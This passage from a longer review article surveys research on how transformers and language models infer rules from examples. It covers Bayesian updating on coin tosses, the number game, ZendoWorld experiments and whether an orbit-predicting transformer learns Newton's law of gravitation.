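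Ujváry and colleagues compare the transformers to tempered Bayesian inference, which uses an α-posterior that gives the evidence too little weight. With α = 0.1, the same ten extra occurrences give odds of only 2 to 1 and a forecast of 0.56. Underweighting the evidence helps when a mixture of the training sources resembles the true source. It would not help if the symbol appeared 90% of the time, because no mixture of these sources can give it a probability above 2/3.

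### Stored tasks and statistics of the prompt

A network could forecast a 90% frequency just by counting how often the symbol has appeared. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that one small transformer can both select stored tasks and use such counts, and they located the two processes inside it.

In their simplest experiment, each training sequence consisted of rolls of one loaded die from a fixed set, and the network forecast the next roll. At every position, a network represents what it has read so far as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. Yan and colleagues define a die's task vector, θ, as the average hidden state after many rolls of that die minus the average over all the dice. With three dice, they found that

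hidden state ≈ overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a part for the latest roll

The weights β are never negative and add up to 1, and they closely tracked the posterior probabilities of the three dice. When the researchers replaced them with other weights, the network's forecasts moved towards the mixture those new weights define. The researchers call this mode Bayesian task retrieval.

Retrieval can only mix the three stored dice. For a new die, the network needs the other mode, extrapolative task learning, which bases predictions on statistics of the prompt. If 30 of 60 rolls were sixes, the network assigns a probability of about one half to a six on the next roll. The corresponding procedure in linear regression is ridge regression.

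Yan and colleagues prove that the second mode can't always fit in the space that the stored tasks occupy. The three task vectors add up to zero, so they lie in a plane, which has k = 2 dimensions. Forecasts for a six-sided die can vary in d = 5 independent ways, because the six probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose that the network's forecasts are within δ of the truth for all dice similar to some new die. Suppose also that its hidden states settle down on long prompts and that a small change in them changes the forecast by at most L times as much. Then for some of these dice the hidden state lies at a distance from the stored-task subspace of at least

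(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1)

where c and C are positive constants. Dice with clearly different forecasts need clearly different hidden states, and a space with too few dimensions runs out of room for them. The bound is informative only if d is large enough compared with k. It also doesn't show that training will find the second mode, or where outside the subspace its hidden states will lie.

The experiments gave a more specific answer. The researchers trained networks on three main tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks that shared the rest. With many minor tasks, the networks' forecasts on new tasks came to match those based on statistics of the prompt, and the hidden states moved almost at right angles to the main task vectors. The researchers then disrupted each set of directions and measured how much of the benefit of reading the prompt disappeared:

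| Experiment | Stored-task directions disrupted: main tasks | Stored-task directions disrupted: new tasks | Other directions disrupted: main tasks | Other directions disrupted: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Values above 100% mean the network did worse than it would have without any context. This is strong evidence that the two modes use different parts of the network's internal space.

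A new die is still not a completely uncovered case, because the prompt contains plenty of evidence about it. The network goes beyond its training by applying a general procedure to a die it has not memorised. Whether it learns to do this seems to depend on how much data it gets for each task. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per minor task constant as they added tasks, the network did not shift to the second mode within the range they could test. Having little data for each task makes individual tasks harder to memorise, which favours a procedure that works for all of them.

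### Symbols absent from training

A general procedure can still fail if the network can't represent its inputs. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", with the reasoning written out. Variable names don't affect the logic, yet standard transformers that solved problems with familiar symbols failed when a problem contained even one symbol absent from training.

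There were two causes. The networks had learnt never to write the unused symbols, which the reasoning now required. Training had also made these symbols almost indistinguishable. A network stores a vector for each symbol, and in training with gradient descent and a penalty on large weights, each step multiplies the distance between two unused symbols' vectors by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the size of the training step, λ the strength of the penalty, r a limit on the size of the network's final hidden state, and p the highest probability the network gives either symbol. Once p is small enough, the vectors keep moving closer together. If ηλ is 0.001 and p is negligible, 5,000 steps shrink the distance between them to less than 1% of its starting value. The same penalty helped in the networks of Izmailov and colleagues because it removed the influence of pixels that had never varied,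 but here it removes a difference that the network needs.

Lazić and colleagues added a component that copies symbols directly from the prompt. With 9,600 different symbols in training, the network could then solve problems with only one new symbol. When all the symbols were new, it failed no matter how many symbols it had trained on. Networks could handle entirely new sets when the symbols' vectors stayed fixed at their random starting values, so the logic itself was not the obstacle. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked if training had enough variety or the network had the copying component.

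The problem also affects larger models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. The vectors for these tokens are more alike than those for ordinary tokens, especially in the smallest model. That model needed about 5,000 steps of fine-tuning to reach 90% accuracy on logic problems written with the reserved tokens, compared with fewer than 500 when the problems used adjectives or letters. Unfamiliar names are less likely to cause the problem because language models build them from familiar tokens.

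### The mix of training examples

Even when a problem only requires more repetitions of a known step, a network may not learn the step from hard examples alone. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two separate chains of points. The network receives a starting point and the links in jumbled order, and must name the end of that point's chain. It can write intermediate points, but it earns a reward only for the final answer.

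A simplified calculation shows why a network learns so little from long chains. Suppose that at each step an untrained network moves forward with 80% probability and otherwise jumps to a random point on either chain. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so its chance of success from k steps away is ½ + ½ × 0.8ᵏ. This is 82% for two steps and 50.0007% for fifty. Moving forward slightly more often would noticeably increase the reward on the short problem but hardly change it on the long one.

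For a simplified one-layer transformer, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training with enough short problems teaches it to follow chains from any starting point. If every problem is long, its behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chains. They saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations:

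| Difficulty levels in training | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last row shows extrapolation to harder problems. A procedure that failed beyond level 10 could have earned the same reward in training, so the data favoured the general procedure without requiring it. But very simple examples alone were not enough to produce this extrapolation.

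Mixing different rules can have less predictable effects. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on number sequences in which each term is a weighted sum of earlier terms, taken modulo 127. They tested new starting values under the trained rules, a more modest kind of generalisation than applying a new rule. When trained on two rules, the network had to infer which one a sequence followed. It learnt the second rule from 30% of that rule's possible sequences, but failed to do so when 5% of the first rule's sequences were added. Conversely, 30% of the first rule's sequences were not enough to learn that rule on their own, but were enough with 50% of the second rule's. The order of training also mattered, as four-layer networks learnt ten rules introduced one at a time, while networks trained on all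 the rules at once never learnt more than four.

Some of the networks that predicted well had learnt a different formula from the intended one. If each term is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous term minus the term four places before it. Both formulas give 11 after 1, 2, 3 and 6, and they agree on every later term. But the second formula can't produce the first prediction, because it needs four earlier terms and only three are available. Networks often learnt the second formula and got the first prediction wrong, which barely affected their average score. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the penalty for errors on that prediction by 40, the networks learnt the intended formula, though they took longer to become accurate on later terms.

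## Do language models infer the rule behind the examples in a prompt?

Most of the experiments so far used small transformers trained on tasks the researchers had chosen. Nobody knows the prior of a general-purpose language model, but researchers can still give it a puzzle that has an exact Bayesian answer under a stated prior, and compare the model's answer with the Bayesian one.

### Coin tosses

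The simplest such puzzle is predicting the tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is unknown. If a learner starts by treating every possible chance as equally likely and then sees h heads in t tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2) on the next toss.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested how well open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, predict coin tosses. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the models that had only been pretrained, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Examples helped more. Three tosses in the prompt brought the forecasts much closer to the true bias, although some gap remained even after 100.

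The researchers then used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 tosses and 25% of the time for the next 50. They described each model's forecasts with two running counts, a for heads and b for tails. After each toss, both counts are multiplied by γ, the count for the side that came up rises by 1, and the forecast probability of heads is a/(a + b). With γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with smaller values older tosses count for less.

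The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Gupta and colleagues call this a slight discount and conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way, with most errors coming from poor priors. That reading is generous given how little evidence some of the models retain. For Llama 3.1 8B, γ was 0.88, so the two counts together never hold much more than eight tosses' worth of evidence. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, γ was 0.31, so the latest toss counted for more than twice as much as all earlier tosses combined. A learner that forgets this quickly can't accurately estimate a fixed bias, though some forgetting makes sense when a coin's bias can change.

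Larger models also make errors. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, one per turn. The forecasts moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, the exact Bayesian forecast for heads is only 76/102, or about 75%.

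Developers can train language models to update their beliefs better. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of a system that recommends products and has to infer a user's preferences from a series of choices. Without special training, language models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce the predictions of an exact Bayesian learner. They conclude that models can learn such reasoning from examples and apply it in new domains.

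This is encouraging evidence that the skill of updating carries over from one subject to another. It is weaker evidence that the skill extends to unfamiliar rules, because a model trained this way also learns any wrong assumptions the Bayesian learner makes about users.

### The number game with a language model

In the coin puzzle the learner has to estimate a quantity, while in the number game the learner has to infer a rule. Bazigaran and Sohn used the number game to compare people with o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. They gave the model 255 sets of one to four examples and asked it about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each. The human answers came from an existing dataset.

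The researchers measured differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers match and 1 when they have nothing in common. People differed from Tenenbaum's Bayesian model by 0.36 on average, and o1-mini differed from it by 0.56. To find out why, the researchers changed one part of the Bayesian model at a time:

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
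|---|---|---|
| Original, with equal weight on mathematical rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Original, with the best-fitting weights | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No preference for smaller rules | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the highest likelihood and ignores the prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version of the Bayesian model without a prior described people worst and o1-mini best. Suppose the only example is 15. "Multiples of 5" has 20 members, so its likelihood is 1/20, while the one-number interval "15" has a likelihood of 1. A learner that ignores the prior therefore accepts 15 and rejects everything else, which is close to what o1-mini did. People also considered nearby numbers and other multiples of 5. The difference shrank with more examples, and with four, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

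These results are weak evidence about current systems, because o1-mini is more than two years old and the prompt encouraged direct yes-or-no answers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B were also tested and generalised less systematically than o1-mini.

### An exception or a new rule?

In the number game, a learner chooses among rules that all fit the examples. A learner has a different problem when the examples stop fitting the kind of rule that has worked so far. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this situation, the Structural Revision Environment, which is small enough for a computer to list all 7,352 possible explanations of a sequence and calculate their exact posterior probabilities.

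Each sequence labels positions numbered from 1 to 16 as 0 or 1, and noise flips each observed label with probability 0.08. The familiar rules are thresholds, where every position from some point upwards is labelled 1. The richer family also contains intervals, where the label returns to 0 above an upper end. Forty percent of the sequences follow a plain threshold, 25% an interval, 20% a threshold with one or two exceptions, and 15% a threshold that moves once.

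In one history of 16 observations, 14 fit a threshold at position 4. The other two are both at position 15, where the label was 0 each time although the threshold implies 1. Noise is an unlikely explanation, since the probability of two such errors is only 0.08², or 0.64%. Position 16, which has not appeared, should be 1 if position 15 is an exception to the threshold, but 0 if the labels are 1 only from position 4 to position 14.

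Both explanations fit the 16 observations equally well, so the choice depends on the prior, as it did for the number 32. Intervals have a total prior of 0.25, divided equally among 120 possible intervals, so this one has a prior of about 1 in 480. For the exception, we multiply the 0.20 prior for sequences that contain exceptions by the probabilities of a threshold at 4 (1 in 16), one exception rather than two (0.676), and an exception at position 15 (1 in 16). This gives about 1 in 1,890, so the interval is about 3.9 times as probable. Once all other possibilities are included, intervals have a posterior of 0.71 and exceptions 0.21.

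Observing a 0 at position 16 would raise the odds in favour of the interval from 3.9 to 1 to about 45 to 1, because a 0 there is 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 times as likely under the interval as under the exception. Observing a 1 would change the odds to about 3 to 1 in favour of the exception.

### How much of the Bayesian shift do models make?

Li, Chen and colleagues tested 14 versions of open language models from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt listed positions and their labels, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each label at every position.

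Their first measurement uses pairs of histories with the same number of anomalies. In one history, the anomalies lie at the top of the range, where an interval can explain them. In the other, they lie where no interval can. Every threshold rule gives the two histories the same likelihood, so a learner that considers only fixed thresholds has no reason to treat them differently. The researchers then look at a position near the top that neither history has covered, and calculate

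κ = (difference between the model's log odds after the two histories) / (the same difference for the exact Bayesian learner)

If the log odds differ by 2 for the exact learner and by 0.5 for the model, then κ = 0.25, meaning the model has made a quarter of the Bayesian shift.

With anomalies at three positions, κ was between 0.09 and 0.43 for all 14 models. A learner with the researchers' hypothesis space and a prior of at least 0.005 on intervals would have a κ above 0.80, so for such a learner, a low prior could explain the models' values only if it were below 0.005. The learner's κ would also rise with the number of anomalous positions. With a prior of 0.02, for example, it would be 0.35 with one position and 1.00 with four. The researchers drew 126 curves for different models and prompt formats, and none matched the learner's curve at any prior.

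### Is there a step at the edge of the rule?

The second measurement concerns where the predictions change. For each interval sequence, the researchers built a matching threshold sequence with the same positions, the same noise and a threshold at the interval's lower end. The two rules agree up to the interval's upper end and disagree above it. An exact learner that considers intervals therefore shifts its predictions above that end and barely changes them well below it. Its log odds jump by about 1.1 at the edge.

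The language models showed no clear jump. Their predictions also shifted by 0.5 to 2.6 in log odds at positions well below the edge, where the interval and the threshold give the same label. When the prompt began with example sequences, the shift shrank smoothly with distance from the anomalies. Without those sequences, the shift was nearly the same at every position in almost every model, as if the model were responding only to the label 0 becoming more common.

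The missing jump is not decisive on its own because the estimates are imprecise. The estimated jump for the OLMo 3 base model was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.08. The shift below the edge is firmer evidence. It was 2.25 in the same model and −0.12 for the exact learner.

A learner limited to thresholds would also shift its predictions below the edge, because it would explain the anomalies by a threshold that has moved. But its κ would be zero. The language models had a nonzero κ, so they responded to where the anomalies were, though not as the interval rule requires. Their predictions may be closer to Bayesian inference under a looser prior, in which neighbouring positions tend to share a label. The experiment can't exclude this, because it compares the models only with learners that consider thresholds, exceptions and intervals. It does show that the models failed to extrapolate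 the interval to positions they had not seen.

Transformers can learn to infer the rule. Small transformers that the researchers trained on the environment itself, with intervals in a quarter of the sequences, had a κ of about 0.98 and showed the expected jump at the edge. Those trained without intervals behaved like an exact learner that gives intervals a prior of zero. Unlike the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on large caps, they did not extrapolate to the rules missing from their training.

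Further training can stop a network from using a rule it has already learnt. After 20,000 more training steps on data without intervals, the small transformers acted as if the prior for an interval had fallen from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 25 million. The researchers could still read the evidence for an interval from the networks' internal activity, and a few hundred steps on the original data restored the behaviour.

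Fine-tuning had a weaker effect on language models. The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 on sequences with or without intervals. Models fine-tuned with intervals acted as if the prior probability of an interval was about 0.35, compared with 0.16 or 0.17 for those fine-tuned without them. When eight example sequences came before the test sequence, this prior was about 1 in 4,000 or less for every model, whatever its fine-tuning. The layout of the prompt mattered far more than whether the fine-tuning data contained intervals.

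Size made little difference within the range tested. Six OLMo models with 32 billion parameters had κ values between 0.23 and 0.33 with three anomalous positions, and also showed no clear jump. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### What reasoning changes

The models made the predictions above without writing out any reasoning. In a second task, Li, Chen and colleagues asked the models to decide whether a better predictor was worth a penalty to the score. A default predictor limited to thresholds forecasts the coming labels. The model can keep it, take a small penalty to treat one position as an exception, take a larger penalty to switch to a predictor that covers every kind of sequence, or wait for the next label before choosing. The score is the total log probability of the coming labels, minus the penalty.

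Even exact knowledge of the posterior doesn't settle this choice. Take the history with two anomalies at position 15, and suppose that switching costs 4 and that 30 rounds remain. If position 16 comes next, these are the expected scores:

| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keep the default predictor | −15.62 |
| Treat position 15 as an exception | −12.86 |
| Switch to the full predictor | −13.32 |
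| Wait for the label at position 16 | −12.53 |

Waiting is best because the label at 16 distinguishes between the two explanations. If position 2 comes next, all the explanations give it the same label, so waiting gains nothing and switching is best.

Without reasoning, the models' decisions hardly depended on the history. In OLMo 3 Instruct, the probability of switching differed by at most 0.01 between the four kinds of sequence. The anomalies did affect the models' label predictions. Where switching was the best choice, these predictions had already moved towards the interval's labels 53% to 65% of the time, yet ten of the 13 models tested never chose to switch there.

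One objection is that the prompt never mentioned intervals, and described the full predictor only as covering "every kind of machine this game can produce". A revised prompt therefore fully described the four kinds of sequence and gave their probabilities. With this prompt, the probability that Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B switched rose from 0.015 to 0.712 on plain threshold sequences. It rose about as much on interval sequences, so the model still did not distinguish the two.

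Reasoning helped with one part of the decision, weighing the relevant quantities. When the prompt stated how much switching would gain per round, most models without reasoning responded to that figure and largely ignored the price and the number of rounds left. Three models that wrote out their reasoning before answering gave all three quantities roughly the right relative weight.

When the task required working out the gain from the history, only Qwen 3 8B could finish its reasoning, typically after about 14,000 tokens. On interval sequences it chose to switch in 18 of 228 cases (8%), while the best policy would have switched in 53%. Its probability of switching was at most 0.06 higher than on matching threshold sequences, and the researchers had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.10 would not count as using the evidence. The words "interval" and "block" each appeared in under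 1% of its written reasoning, which mostly described a single boundary. This suggests that the model seldom considered the right kind of rule, but the result comes from one small model.

### Finding a rule by experiment

A person unsure about position 15 could ask to see position 16. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses a version of the board game Zendo to test whether AI agents make informative choices like this. Each scene shows between one and seven blocks, wedges and pyramids in different colours and orientations. A hidden rule, such as "an odd number of pieces", determines which scenes qualify.

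The player first sees one scene that follows the rule and one that breaks it. On each turn, the player builds a new scene, predicts whether it follows the rule, and learns the answer. After a correct prediction, the player may guess the rule, and sees a counterexample if the guess is wrong. The player has up to 30 examples to find the exact rule.

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in three agents. The first only prompted the model. The second used it to recognise objects, then searched for a program that fitted the labels. The third used it to propose rules and kept a weighted collection of them as an approximate posterior. A reference agent had a vision network trained on these scenes and a formal language that could express 21 of the 22 hidden rules. People played six of the 22 games.

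| Player | Rules found from images | Rules found from exact text descriptions | Correct predictions about scenes (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (six games) | 73.3% | – | 53.9% |
| Reference agent | 95.5% | 95.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted directly | 44.5% | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 mini with program search | 18.2% | 48.5% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5 mini with an approximate posterior | 13.6% | 24.2% | 75.2% |

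On the six games that people played, the directly prompted agent found the rule 40% of the time.

Replacing the images with exact descriptions, which removes perception errors, more than doubled the program-search agent's success rate. The directly prompted agent improved by only 13 percentage points and still failed in over 40% of games, so most of its failures had some cause other than misperception.

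Many of these were errors of induction. When given images, the directly prompted agent won 67.5% of games with simple counting rules, such as "at least three blue pieces", but only about 30% of those with more complex rules. It never found "an odd number of flat wedges", even when given text, while half of the people did. Counterexamples sometimes made its guesses worse. In a game with the rule "at least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid", the agent came close by its seventh guess and then moved further away as it revised, as did one of the human players.

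The only rule the reference agent never found was "the same number of blue pieces and red pieces". It couldn't express this rule because the researchers had deliberately left the necessary term out of its language. Seven out of ten people found the rule. The program-search agent, which had a more general language that could compare quantities, found it in two games out of three when given text descriptions.

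The agent with the approximate posterior predicted labels best but found the fewest rules. This may be partly because players predict the labels of scenes they built themselves. The most informative scene is one that half of the remaining plausible rules would label one way and half the other, so a player can expect to predict its label correctly only half the time. A player with a high score may therefore have built scenes that gave it little information about the rule.

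An earlier version of the method did well on a different measure. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), players experimented on Zendo scenes described in text and then classified eight new ones. GPT-4 Turbo with an approximate posterior classified an average of 6.55 correctly, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for a language model prompted directly. Players could score better on this test without finding the exact rule, which ZendoWorld requires.

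More recent models did not do clearly better. With direct prompting and images, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 45.5% of the rules and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found 18.2%. With program search, each found 36.4%. Developers have released stronger models since these mid-2026 tests, and the results may not hold for them.

To study the choice of experiments separately, the researchers used text descriptions and measured how much each proposed scene could reveal. They listed up to 20 of the simplest rules that fitted all the examples so far. If these rules give a new scene a probability p of qualifying, its expected information gain is

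−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A scene gives 1 bit of information if equally weighted rules split evenly on it, but only 0.29 bits if 19 out of 20 agree. After about ten examples, the scenes proposed by the directly prompted agent and the agent with the approximate posterior gave almost no information. The measure considers only rules in the reference agent's language, so it could miss the value of scenes that test other ideas. But those two agents also found far fewer rules than the reference agent.

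Random scenes were more informative than those chosen by any agent built on GPT-5 mini, and only the reference agent chose more informative ones. The 2024 study also found that language models did not consistently propose better experiments than chance. An agent that compares only wrong rules will pick scenes that distinguish between those rules, but these scenes may reveal little about the right one. A random scene has some chance of contradicting all the wrong rules the agent is considering.

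## Does a model that predicts orbits hold the law of gravitation?

In the number game and in Zendo, a player who finds the rule can use it only to judge more numbers or scenes, but a law of physics can be used to answer other kinds of question. Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton's laws lead to the same ellipses, but they also give the force on the planet and apply to motions that are not orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that matches Kepler at predicting orbits also extrapolates as Newton's laws require.

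### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Each sequence listed positions at intervals of a week or six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins so the network could predict positions as a language model predicts words. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

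They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In one test, the network received the true forces at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In another, the researchers fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They summarised its predictions by symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions produced five formulas:

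| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

A reference model received the true masses, positions and velocities, and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples.

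Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are better evidence that it lacks Newton's law than that it has five other laws, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. The second formula always gives a value between 0.54 and 1, whereas the planets' masses alone make the true forces vary by a factor of up to 10,000. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short one fits, and which formula it returns may then depend on the sample.

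The masses also complicate the test. A planet's mass affects the force on it but cancels out of its acceleration, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit, and their positions reveal almost nothing about their masses. The reference model received the masses directly, while the transformer had only two labelled points from each test system to learn from. But this is probably not the main cause of the failure. The network still did badly in the test on our own solar system, where the researchers removed each planet's mass from the problem by rescaling the forces so that the strongest force on each planet was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

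The training data also did not favor Newton's law of gravitation over Kepler's laws. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. Both accounts predict the same positions for such orbits, so no held-out orbit can distinguish them. A close pass between two heavy planets could, but the data contained none.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

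### How the inductive bias probe works

Force is only one quantity that depends on Newton's laws. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network extrapolates from small amounts of new data. The tester first defines a set of states and assigns each input to one of them. In a board game, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.

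The tester then gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on a small set of inputs with these labels. After recording its predictions for other inputs, the tester starts again from the original network with new random labels. A network that extrapolates by state should give two inputs the same answer whenever they lead to the same state, but not consistently give the same answer to inputs that lead to different states. Two scores measure this:

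R-IB = probability of the same answer, given the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same answer, given different states

A counter starts at position 1 on a track with two positions. Each move takes it right (R), takes it left (L) or leaves it where it is (S). The fine-tuning data contain the sequences R, which ends at position 2, and S, which ends at position 1. There are four ways to label the two positions. The held-out sequences are SR and RS, which both end at position 2, and SS, which ends at position 1.

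| Learner | Same answer for SR and RS | Same answer for sequences ending at different positions |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 100% | 50% |
| Looks only at the last move | 50% | 75% |
| Gives every sequence the same answer | 100% | 100% |

The ideal figure in the last column is 50%, because two random labels match half the time. The learner that uses the last move treats RS like SS, although they end at different positions. The probe needs both scores because a learner can treat equal states alike just by treating everything alike, as the third one does. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

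For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were weighted sums of these quantities, then compared its answers with those of a learner that had the true state. The network gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and its answers diverged for orbits whose states were very close.

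### Boards with the same legal moves

The researchers also applied the probe to a longer version of the track, with up to five positions, and to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move. The transformer's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the track and 99.9% of the time in Othello, but its scores on the probe were much less impressive:

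| Network | R-IB, five positions | D-IB, five positions | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer before training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Trained Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Scores on the track were high when it had few positions and fell as the number grew. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the same pattern across the study, with models doing well on the simplest systems and quickly getting worse as the systems became more complex. The transformer did worse than the other designs on the track, possibly because it can work out the position again from the whole list of moves, while an LSTM has to carry the position forward from move to move.

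Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by which moves are legal next. On a five-position track, the three inner positions all allow the same moves, and many different Othello boards share the same legal moves. The researchers therefore calculated the D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. It was lower for pairs with the same legal moves in every design on both tasks. For the transformer in Othello, it was 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often misplaced discs but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

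Grouping boards by their legal moves suits the original training task, which rewards legal moves, but it leads to errors on a new task that depends on the rest of the board. The transformer only tends to group boards this way. Its D-IB of 0.46 means that it still partly distinguished boards with the same legal moves.

### Can fine-tuning miss what a network knows?

A low probe score could mean that the network has no information about the state, or that it has the information but fine-tuning on about 100 examples settles on some other feature that fits the labels. The small transformers that stopped applying the interval rule after further training are a similar case, because they still contained the evidence for an interval.

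Vafa and colleagues' own results suggest that the Othello networks knew more than the probe revealed. The researchers trained networks on three new questions about the board, and the transformer did much better if it had first learnt to predict moves:

| Question about the board | Accuracy without earlier training | Accuracy after training on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
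| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on moves clearly helped the transformer learn about boards. Vafa and colleagues report that the probe scores correlate with performance on these three questions, but for Othello the untrained transformer matched or beat the trained one on both probe scores, even though it did worse on the questions.

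Increasing fine-tuning from 50 to 500 steps hardly changed the transformer's Othello scores on the probe. With 500 examples instead of 100, it separated different boards better (D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85) but treated identical boards less consistently (R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58).

The probe is therefore a good test of how a network will extrapolate when someone adapts it to a new problem with little data, but a weaker test of what information the network contains. Researchers have since examined the orbital network's internals.

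### Which changes make a Newtonian model appear?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the 7,000 coordinate bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so the network initially has no information about which bins are neighbours. The researchers tested Vafa and colleagues' trained network with a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal values to a chosen quantity. The best weighted sum predicted a bin's coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions this poorly would struggle to calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on the square of that distance.

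Using fewer bins helps. In experiments with simple waves, the remaining error in the map of positions followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But if the bins are too wide, the predictions become imprecise.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and penalise the squared error of its predictions. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to accumulating errors. In a long orbit, each prediction becomes part of the network's next input, so small errors build up until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, which teaches the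 network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size they tried.

Better coordinates alone did not produce a Newtonian model. The outcome depended on the context length, the number of earlier positions the network can use:

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
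|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

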